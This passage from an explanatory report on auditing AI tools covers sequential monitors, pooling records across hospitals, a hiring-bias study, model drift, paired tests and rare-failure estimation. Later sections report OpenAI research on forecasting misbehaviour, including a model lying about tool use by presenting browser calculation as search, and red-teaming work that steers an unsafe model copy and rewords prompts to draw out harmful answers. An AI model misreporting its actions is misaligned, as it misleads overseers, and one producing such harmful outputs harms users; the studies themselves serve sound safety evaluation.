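2. A failure is ten times as likely at the bad rate (0.10/0.01), so each failure multiplies the score by 10.
3. A success is slightly less likely at the bad rate (0.90/0.99), so each success multiplies the score by about 0.91.
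4. The auditor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

One failure isn't enough to raise the alarm, because it brings the score to 10 at most. Two failures and 16 successes give a score of about 21.8, and a seventeenth success lowers it to 19.8. Two failures within the first 18 cases therefore raise the alarm, as do three within the first 44. If the tool really fails 10 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance of an alarm within 44 cases, or about 11 weeks.

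The threshold of 20 comes from an argument about betting. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909, which is 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the monitoring lasts and whenever the auditor looks. This holds even if the decisions are dependent, as long as each has at most a 1 percent chance of failure given everything that came before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends this family of methods for continuous monitoring, but notes that nobody had yet applied them to assessing evidence for AI governance.

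The guarantee covers one monitor with correct input. Thirty hospitals, each using one monitor, could expect up to 1.5 false alarms in total. If reviewers wrongly fault 3 percent of sound decisions, the apparent failure rate is about 4 percent and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Why a quiet monitor is weak evidence

A limit on false alarms doesn't imply that a monitor can detect anything. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a score that never changes, which satisfies the guarantee and is useless. The monitor in the example is much better than that, but it is designed to detect a rate of 10 percent:

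| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm in the first 200 decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 percent | 13 percent |
| 3 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | Over 99 percent |

If the tool's true failure rate is below about 4 percent, the score tends to fall over time, so waiting longer adds little. A tool that fails twice as often as agreed will probably never trigger the alarm.

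A long run of successes also makes the monitor slow to detect a change. After 200 successes, the score is about five billionths. If an update then raises the failure rate to 10 percent, the alarm sounds after about 150 more cases on average, or nine months. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* describes a remedy in which the auditor divides the initial stake among many possible starting dates, so early successes can't use up all of it. The auditor can also replace the fixed bad rate with an estimate that follows the data. In simulations, combining the two methods detected faults more often than the simpler versions did.

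The example's monitor can fail to raise an alarm even when there are many failures. If one decision in every 25 fails, evenly spaced, the hospital has eight failures in a year instead of the expected two, but the score never reaches 20. An ordinary year-end test would detect the excess, because luck alone produces that many failures only about one time in 1,000. An auditor can use both methods by splitting the permitted 5 percent chance of a false alarm between them, with the sequential alarm set at 40 instead of 20 and a single year-end test at the 2.5 percent level.

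## Does combining data from several deployers help?

The 30 hospitals in the invented example use the same tool, so an auditor could combine their records. Together the hospitals make 6,000 decisions a year, 600 of them about group B. If the hospitals are alike in every way that affects the tool, the auditor could use the combined records to answer in months questions that would take a decade with one hospital's records.

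| What the auditor wants to do | One hospital | 30 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Support a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent with a clean record | 15 years | 6 months |
| Detect a 10-point gap in referral rates | 10.5 years | 4 months |
| Detect a 10-point gap in false negative rates | 26 years | 10.5 months |
| See five members of a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of patients | 2.5 years | 1 month |

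But hospitals usually differ in which patients they treat, how they write notes and how closely they follow the tool's advice. These differences make a combined record less informative about the tool in general and can hide harm at individual hospitals.

### Why 6,000 cases can count as 550

Two patients at the same hospital usually have more in common than two patients at different hospitals, so the second adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. With n cases at each hospital,

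effective sample size = total number of cases / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 200 cases at each hospital and an r of 0.05, the divisor is 10.95, so 6,000 cases carry about as much information as 550 independent ones. If r were 1, the effective sample size would be 30, the number of hospitals. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that there is then no advantage in measuring more than one patient per site.

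| Cases in the combined record | Effective sample size at r = 0.01 | Effective sample size at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hospitals with 20 cases each (600) | 504 | 308 |
| 30 hospitals with 200 cases each (6,000) | 2,007 | 548 |
| 30 hospitals with 2,000 cases each (60,000) | 2,858 | 594 |
| 300 hospitals with 20 cases each (6,000) | 5,042 | 3,077 |

At an r of 0.05, 30 hospitals can never supply the equivalent of more than 600 independent cases, however long they keep records, so recruiting more hospitals helps far more than waiting for the same 30 to record more cases.

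This loss applies when the auditor wants to generalise to other hospitals, such as one that is about to buy the tool. An auditor who only wants the average failure rate at these 30 hospitals can count all 6,000 cases in full. If none of the 6,000 decisions failed, the upper bound on the average failure rate is 0.05 percent for these 30 hospitals and about 0.55 percent for hospitals in general, where the effective sample size is 548.

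The same r also implies different amounts of variation between hospitals, depending on how common the outcome is. For a referral rate of 50 percent, an r of 0.05 means that a typical hospital's true rate is about 11 points from the average. For a failure rate of 1 percent, it means a typical hospital is 2.2 points from the average, which is possible only if most hospitals have almost no failures and a few have many. If failure rates instead typically differ from the average by about half a point, r is only 0.0025, and the 6,000 cases are worth about 4,000 independent ones.

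Auditors can sometimes make a first guess at r from published figures. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives estimates for 39 characteristics of adults with several chronic conditions, and *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* uses national data on newborns. Neither paper covers an AI tool's errors, so an auditor should replace the guess with an estimate from the hospitals' own records as soon as possible.

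### Comparing groups within each hospital

A comparison between groups can avoid most of this loss, because if a hospital refers unusually many patients from both groups, the difference between them stays the same. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show that the size of the loss depends on how evenly the groups are spread over the sites. They replace the divisor with 1 + (S − 1)r, where S is near zero if every site has the same mix of groups and grows as the mixes diverge. They derived this formula for continuous outcomes, but it is a reasonable approximation for referral rates near 50 percent.

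Their example has ten centres and 343 patients, about a quarter of them in one group, with an r of 0.10:

| How the groups are spread | S | Divisor | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same mix at every centre | 0.14 | 0.91 | 377 |
| Mix varies widely | 5.79 | 1.48 | 232 |
| Each centre has only one group | 33.77 | 4.28 | 80 |

When hospitals have nearly the same mix of patient groups, the effective sample size is larger than the actual number of patients, because comparing patients within each hospital removes the variation between hospitals. In the invented example, 10 percent of patients at every hospital are in group B, so the test for a 10-point gap still takes about four months.

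If group B were instead an ethnic minority whose members all went to three of the 30 hospitals, the auditor could not tell whether a low referral rate came from the tool's treatment of group B or from something else about those hospitals. At an r of 0.05, the power to detect the 10-point gap would not rise above about one-third, no matter how many years of records the auditor collected.

Vierron and Giraudeau's formula assumes that the gap between groups is the same at every site. For an AI tool, that assumption is often in doubt.

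### Shared faults and local faults

A fault is in the shared model if the tool would make the same mistake with the same file at any hospital. A tool that can't read photographed scan reports has such a fault. Other faults arise from local patients, settings or staff. One hospital might leave pages out of its files or choose a stricter cut-off for referral.

Combining records is good for exposing faults that hospitals share, but it can make local faults harder to detect. If each of 30 hospitals sees two photographed reports a year, their combined records contain 60. But suppose the failure rate is 1 percent at 29 hospitals and 5 percent at the other one, where staff scan only half of each file. The combined rate is 1.13 percent, too close to 1 percent to cause alarm. At that hospital alone, ten failures in a year instead of the expected two would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 years.

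Deployers of the same product may not have the same model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a tool from Epic Systems, a hospital software supplier. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study covered about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients.

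The tool gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise the alarm at a score of 14, and another at 37. At these cut-offs, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. The chance that the tool gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it ranged from 82 to 92 percent. The results don't separate the effects of tuning and differences between patients, but either way a single combined figure would be a poor guide for any one hospital. A hospital that needs a cut-off of 14 but uses 37 would miss more cases than it intended.

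### The pymetrics study

Hiring provides the clearest example of what combined records can hide. The company pymetrics built screening tools for employers in which applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as attention to risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from people chosen at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider the others.

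Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. In the combined data, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 percent of the highest, so the models pass the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

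US guidelines, however, call for assessing each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position. They counted adverse impact if a group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
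| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6 percent) | 82 (10.6 percent) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5 percent) | 47 (5.3 percent) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1 percent) | 6 (0.8 percent) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9 percent) | 4 (0.5 percent) |

The correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, aims here to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged results to 5 percent. About four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants might therefore be false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to law enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer. This is right if the agency has an independent reason to look at that employer, but an agency that picks the worst of 772 results still needs the correction.

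About 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants went to the 82 positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have been recommended. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure is 29,320.

Following official guidance, the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, 974 of the 1,746 positions, or 56 percent, have no result. The study doesn't report how many of these had too few Black applicants and how many had no data. Race was missing for about 60 percent of applicants, and employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. Most positions went untested for Black applicants even though the average position received 2,404 applications, far more than the hypothetical hospital's 200 decisions.

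A test can meet the minimum and still have little power. Suppose a position has 30 Black applicants and 120 white ones, and the model recommends 58 percent of the white applicants. The difference is statistically significant only if the model recommends about 38 percent of the Black applicants or fewer, a ratio of 0.66, so a ratio of 0.75 would fail the four-fifths test but not count as adverse impact in the study. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their results underestimate the problem.

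Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how the combined figures could look acceptable. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview that they found roughly this (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*). Grouping the positions by type of occupation still hid nearly all of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering jobs had ratios below four-fifths, for Black and Asian applicants.

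Combined rates can also hide a disadvantage that a group faces in every position. Suppose one position has acceptance rates of 80 percent for white applicants and 60 percent for Black applicants, and another has rates of 40 and 30 percent. The ratio is 0.75 in both, which fails the four-fifths test. But if three-quarters of Black applicants apply for the first position and three-quarters of white applicants apply for the second, the combined rates are 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 50 percent for white applicants.

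The pymetrics data came from 555 different models, only 42 of which served more than one employer, so combining them was harder to justify than combining data from 30 hospitals that use one tool. The study also covers only one company, whose method is unusual, and it can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well. Bana told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence and that she guesses behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Still, the study shows that an audit of a provider's combined record, which the official example for New York City's hiring law appears to accept, can miss disparities in one position out of ten.

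### Between full pooling and none

Suppose the referral tool refers 50 percent of group A at all 30 hospitals. It refers 30 percent of group B at 15 of them and 70 percent at the other 15, so every hospital has a 20-point disparity. But an auditor who pools the records finds that the tool refers 50 percent of each group. With 600 group B patients, the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap extends only about 3.5 points in either direction, so the tool passes an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points.

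Testing each hospital separately would reveal that something is wrong. Each test has a power of 45 percent, so after a year 13 or 14 of the 30 hospitals should show a significant gap, about half of them in each direction. If the tool treated both groups alike, only one or two would. But the auditor couldn't tell which of the other hospitals were affected. After a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, only about three of the gaps would still be significant.

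A random-effects meta-analysis combines the hospitals' results without assuming that they all have the same gap:

1. Each hospital calculates its own gap and standard error. Here the standard error is about 11 points.
2. The analyst measures how widely the gaps vary. Luck alone would produce a typical spread of 11 points, but the observed spread is about 23 points. The true gaps must therefore have a spread of about 20 points, because 23² is roughly 11² + 20².
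3. The analyst averages the gaps, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The weights also take account of the true spread, so large hospitals dominate less than they would in a simple total.
4. The analyst calculates a prediction interval, which is the range likely to contain the true gap at another, similar hospital.

The average gap is close to zero, with a confidence interval of about 8 points in either direction. The prediction interval extends about 40 points in either direction. That is too wide, because the method assumes a bell curve when all the true gaps are exactly 20 points. But it would still stop anyone from concluding that the tool treats both groups alike at every hospital.

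The analyst can also test whether the hospitals differ at all. The usual statistic, Q, adds up the squared distances of the gaps from their average, each divided by the squared standard error. For 30 hospitals with the same true gap, Q averages 29 and exceeds 43 less than 5 percent of the time. In this example it would be about 130. One year of combined records is enough to detect these opposite disparities with near certainty, although most individual hospitals couldn't detect their own. If the true gaps had a spread of only 5 points, however, the test would detect the differences only about 17 percent of the time.

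Medical reviews show that an average can hide differences between studies. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* combines studies of models that predict which sepsis patients will die. On average, the models gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived about 79 percent of the time. But 96 percent of the variation between studies could not be explained by chance, and the review warns against treating the average as generally valid. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* likewise emphasises prediction intervals over a single combined figure.

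A meta-analysis shows how much hospitals differ, but an auditor also needs to know which ones to investigate. Partial pooling gives a best guess for each hospital by drawing its result towards the average. In the example, the true spread is large compared with the standard error, so a hospital's 20-point gap shrinks only to about 15 points. But here again, the method can understate a single exception. If 29 hospitals treated both groups alike and one refused all of group B, that hospital's 50-point gap would shrink to about 20 points.

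*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) shows what partial pooling can achieve with real data, though it concerns employers rather than AI. It used an experiment in which researchers sent up to 1,000 fictitious applications to each of 108 large US companies. Applications with distinctively Black names received 7 percent fewer replies on average, but the worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Each company's figures were noisy, so Kline and colleagues graded 97 companies by combining each one's result with the overall pattern.

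Using only the companies' own results and the overall pattern allowed three grades, which explained about 19 percent of the variation in racial gaps. Adding each company's industry allowed four grades, which explained 47 percent, and only about 5 percent of pairs of companies were expected to be ranked in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22 percent more often than Black applicants.

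Hospital auditors could use similar information. If they suspected beforehand that note format mattered, and the 15 hospitals that under-refer group B all used the same format, they could combine those hospitals' records. The combined records would include 300 group B patients a year, and the 20-point gap would be about seven standard errors wide.

### When old evidence expires

A hospital can also combine its own records from different years, but only if the tool stays the same. When the tool relies on another company's language model, the hospital may not know that the tool has changed.

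Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly this can happen. Language models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founders differed only in their names, pronouns and universities. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total.

By the second audit, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first, and a third was no longer available through the same service. OpenAI still offered the fourth, GPT-4.1, under the same name, but its preferences had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found a change that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the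 strictest test. The 2025 data don't record which model answered, so the cause is unknown.

The preference for elite universities in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, even though the model's name and settings stayed the same. Facchini ran each model only twice in that period, which isn't enough to rule out that the preference normally varies this much.

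The direction of the bias was much more stable. All 16 runs, across old and new models, favoured elite universities. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has this bias, even though each audit result applies only to one model on one date, and suggests auditing successive models together. This approach is promising for large biases that many models share. But Facchini chose this bias partly because it was large and present in every model, so the finding is weak evidence about whether rare failures persist across models.

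Even a persistent bias can change form. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

These changes can make some questions unanswerable for a low-volume deployment. If the provider replaces the model every year, one hospital never has more than 200 decisions from the same version. Ten years of records would contain 2,000 decisions, but if versions differ as much as hospitals do at an r of 0.05, they would provide only as much information as about 183 independent cases. They would also describe the average version rather than the current one, which is what the hospital wants to know about. Thirty hospitals together could complete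 the four-month test before the next replacement.

Combining data from several deployers helps only if they all use the same version and record which one it is. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations were using its new sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the old one. The new model did better than the old one at all four health systems in the study, so a combined record of "the Epic model" would have mixed results from two tools of different quality.

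Providers don't promise deployers enough notice of model changes to plan for them. Facchini found stated notice periods of up to six months and no contract that guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the provider promised six months and gave three. Facchini recommends that deployers use a fixed version where possible, log which model answered each request, and start a new audit when the provider announces a replacement or redirects requests to another model.

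### What deployers would have to share

Before hospitals can combine their records, they need to agree on what counts as a failure and look for failures equally hard. If two hospitals have the same failure rate, but one discovers 90 percent of its failures and the other 30 percent, the more careful hospital will seem three times as dangerous. Even a common definition may not be enough. Wong and colleagues used the same clinical criteria for sepsis at all four health systems. On Epic's advice, they left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This rule removed about 10 percent of sepsis cases at one health system and 30 percent at another.

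Many organisations collect only incident reports, which omit the number of decisions that could have gone wrong. Suppose the provider of the referral tool receives 12 reports of wrongly withheld referrals, three of them about group B. If group B makes up 10 percent of patients, its failure rate appears to be three times that of group A. But if group B makes up 25 percent of patients at the hospitals that send reports, the two groups have the same failure rate. Each hospital would therefore need to report how many decisions the tool made for each group, including in months without incidents.

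Deployers also have reasons not to share their data. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, and companies fear bad publicity. In the pymetrics study, the researchers' agreement let the company remove confidential information from their paper but not block its publication. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

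Deployers can do much of the analysis without sharing individual records. The four health systems in the sepsis study analysed their own data and shared only the results. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for several customers of the same AI model, in which each customer shares its error rate for every subgroup, the number of people in it and a measure of how much individual results vary. The method estimates a common pattern from these figures, then moves each customer's results part of the way towards it.

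Khodak and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts income. They trained it on data from California and treated 50 other US states and territories as customers. With a tenth of the data, the method roughly halved the typical error of the subgroup estimates. Halving the error would otherwise take about four times as many cases. The method improved the estimates for 48 of the 50 customers and was useful even with only two. Like other forms of partial pooling, it shrinks the estimated disparities, so Khodak and colleagues advise examining confidence intervals too.

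Totals can still reveal private information. If a hospital reports that it had two patients in a subgroup and the tool turned down both, anyone who knows one of them was in the subgroup learns that the tool turned that patient down. Hospitals can hide their own totals by agreeing on random numbers in pairs. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its total and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel out when a coordinator adds up the totals.

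A coordinator who receives only the combined referral counts would miss disparities that run in opposite directions at different hospitals, but the hospitals can avoid this by sharing three other sums in the same way. Each hospital calculates a weight, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. It then submits the weight, the weight times its gap, and the weight times the square of its gap. From the sums of these three figures, the coordinator can calculate the average gap and Q, and so test whether the hospitals differ without seeing any one hospital's results. Each hospital can then compare its own gap with the average and decide whether to investigate.

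## Can auditors' own tests make up for missing cases?

Auditors can run far more tests on an AI tool than a hospital has patients, but how far these tests can replace missing patients depends on what the auditors want to learn. They can easily find out whether the tool reacts to one particular detail in a file, but will find it much harder to learn how often it will fail on future patients.

### Changing one detail at a time

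In a paired test, the auditor submits the same file twice and changes only the patient's group. Suppose the auditor does this with all 200 files from one year at a hospital. The tool gives the same advice both times for 188 files. For the other 12, it refers the patient under only one of the two group labels, and 11 of these differences disadvantage group B.

If the label had no effect, each of the 12 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. Of the 4,096 (2^12) possible results, 13 have at least 11 differences against group B, and another 13 have at least 11 against group A. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 26/4,096, or about 0.006. This is the exact McNemar test.

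The net effect is ten referrals in 200, or 5 percentage points. Comparing 200 group A patients with 200 different group B patients would give a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The paired test has a standard error of 1.7 points, because both versions of a file describe the same illness. It also lets auditors use group A's files in place of group B's, which are scarce because the hospital sees only 20 group B patients a year.

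Language models complicate this because their output is partly random, so the same file can produce different advice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient files ten times each through a language model that made six kinds of clinical decision. Two runs of the same file led to different decisions 8.7 percent of the time. The figure was 2.2 percent for transfers to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

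By that standard, 12 differing pairs out of 200 is unremarkable. An auditor who only counted differences would find nothing wrong, although 11 out of 12 in one direction is strong evidence of bias. The count is a weak measure because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show, a label that shifts the probability of a decision by d raises the expected share of differing pairs by only d². A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds just one percentage point to that share. A test of direction would miss a tool that favours group A in some files and group B in as many others.

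Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used paired tests to look for a well-documented bias among human doctors, who give minority patients less pain treatment. They submitted up to 56 written cases to 17 language models, several of them at more than one setting, and varied the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, average pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise. The few differences that passed a weaker correction favoured Black patients.

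Small choices in a test's design can hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. In Young and Matthews' pilot, the files included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so no difference between groups could appear. The researchers removed the rating and also ran tests in which only a name hinted at race and sex, in case models had learned to be careful when a file states them outright. One model then seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of this difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for white men. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they could have mistaken an effect of that name for a bias against the group.

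The results also depend on which file the altered one is compared with. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added single lines to 352 children's emergency records, such as a note that the family had no insurance. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its urgency rating in 16 percent of these tests, and in 5 percent after the researchers trained it further for the task. But they compared each altered file with one that had no added line, so some changes may reflect the extra text rather than what it said. To control for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues' software includes a version of the file with a sham attribute.

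### Why a paired test can miss proxies

A paired test shows whether a tool directly uses the detail the auditor changes. It can miss proxies, other facts that tend to go with group membership. Aljohani and colleagues cite an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used healthcare costs as a measure of illness. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because past spending on them was lower. Changing the race in a file would leave the costs as they were, so a paired test would miss this bias.

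The referral tool could have the same kind of fault if group B's notes were shorter or came from clinics with older scanners. An auditor can vary these details too, but only after suspecting that they matter. If group B consists of people with an unusual form of the condition, the auditor can't switch a case's group by changing one word, because these patients' symptoms and scans differ, and perhaps the right treatment does too. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that, even with ethnicity, swapping a label shows how the model responds to the wording, not what would have happened to that person in another group.

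A paired test that finds a consistent difference is much more informative than one that finds none, because a tool can pass every such test and still miss more group B patients who need surgery. Only the slow comparison of real error rates would show that.

### Running the same cases again

Since runs are cheap, an auditor might submit each of the hospital's 200 files 1,000 times and report 200,000 results. This doesn't create new cases. If the auditor wants to estimate a rate for future patients, such as the referral rate, the variance of the estimate is

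b/n + w/(nk)

for n cases run k times each. Here b is the variance between cases, or how much the tool's usual answer differs from patient to patient, and w is the variance within a case, or how much its answers to the same file differ from run to run. Only the second term shrinks as k grows.

Suppose the tool refers half of all patients, b is 0.20 and w is 0.05. Two runs of the same file then disagree 10 percent of the time, close to the rate that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured.

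| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs | Standard error of the referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 3.2 points |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 1.8 points |

The auditor learns about as much from the 200,000 runs as from running 250 different cases once each. Repeated runs are similarly limited as a test of safety. If the tool handles all 200 files correctly 1,000 times each, the auditor has learned a lot about those 200 patients, but the tool could still fail on up to 1.5 percent of future patients.

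Young and Matthews ran into this limit with the six cases they wrote themselves. Each comparison between groups used 30 or 60 pairs, but all the pairs came from the same six cases. If each case counts as one observation, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^6, or 0.031, even when all six cases differ in the same direction. After correcting for seven comparisons, no result from these cases could reach significance, so the statistical evidence had to come from the 50 clinician-written cases.

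Repeated runs can instead show how much one patient's advice depends on chance. A doctor would want to know if the tool had a 30 percent chance of giving the opposite advice.

### Replaying past cases

When a provider replaces the model behind a tool, the auditor can run old cases through the new version before it is used with any patient. OpenAI has tried this on a very large scale, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

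1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model grades the replies for 20 known kinds, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
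5. After release, the same graders measure the real rates, so that the researchers can check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four successive ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. On the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the usual test in seven (54 percent). The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

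The worst forecast for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to differences between the test set-up and the live system. Overall, the simulation was no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same, but it did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

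Even with this much data, auditors cannot reliably measure or discover rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. To estimate when an audit would discover a new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed that it would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 sampled replies and up to ten new kinds to find, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about 0.003 percent, or 20 expected occurrences.

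### Replay with a few hundred files

By the same rule, the smallest rate detectable in 200 files is about 10 percent. A hospital can detect lower rates because specialists can read every file and don't need ten examples to notice something. But however carefully they read, they can't learn more from 200 replayed files than from 200 new patients.

Replaying old cases helps with updates, which otherwise force an auditor to start counting again. A hospital with ten years of files could run all 2,000 through the current version in minutes. If the hospital knows the right answers and the tool gets every one right, the result supports a failure rate of at most 0.15 percent for patients like these. This works only if the hospital kept each file as it stood on the day of the decision and the provider didn't use the files to train the new version. Old files may also differ from new ones. Williams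 and colleagues suspect that their forecasts would have improved if they had used only the most recent conversations.

A hospital can also run its files through the old and new versions of the tool and compare the advice. If the advice differs for 12 of 200 files, specialists can review those 12 in six hours, at half an hour each, and judge whether the update has made the tool better or worse. This review will miss mistakes that both versions make.

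An auditor without enough private files could try public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated OpenAI's simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for data that old. But longer tasks with tools are scarce in WildChat, and the errors for failures tied to them were about 37 times as large as for other failures. Public data can replace private data only where the two are similar, and there may be no public files for a rare condition.

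### Three kinds of rare failure

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the probability of events too rare to count. Which of them could help depends on what is rare. (A prompt is the input to a language model, here the patient's file and any instructions.)

| What is rare | Example with the referral tool | How an auditor might find it |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The tool judges an ordinary file correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 and wrongly once | Many runs of the same file |
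| The prompt | One file in 10,000 contains a phrase that always leads to wrong advice | Many files, or a search through artificial ones |
| The real-world situation | A new scanner produces reports unlike any that the tool has handled | Someone has to think of it, or it has to happen |

Rare outputs matter most in systems that answer millions of people. At one hospital, an output with a probability of one in 10,000 would occur about once in 50 years, and across all 30 hospitals about once every 20 months. In low-volume deployments, rare prompts and situations are a greater risk than rare outputs, because they can affect the same patients every time.

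### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by making it more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful answers.

1. The researchers make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal computations in a direction associated with harmful answers.
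2. The unsafe copy answers the same prompt several hundred times.
3. Another model judges which answers are harmful.
4. Each harmful answer gets a weight, which is the probability that the original model would have produced it divided by the probability that the unsafe copy would.
5. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of answers, is the estimate for the original model.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe copy once in ten. In 500 answers, the copy produces about 50 harmful ones. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original itself would most likely contain no harmful ones.

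Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries.

The estimate holds only for the exact prompt. When the researchers reworded the requests without trying to trick the model, the probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimate from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A very low estimate for one patient's file would therefore give little assurance if another doctor might have phrased the notes differently. The method also requires the model's weights, so a provider could use it, but an auditor who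 sees only outputs could not.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

An auditor can estimate the risk from rare prompts by measuring how quickly the risk rises among the worst prompts in a small test and assuming that it keeps rising in the same way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

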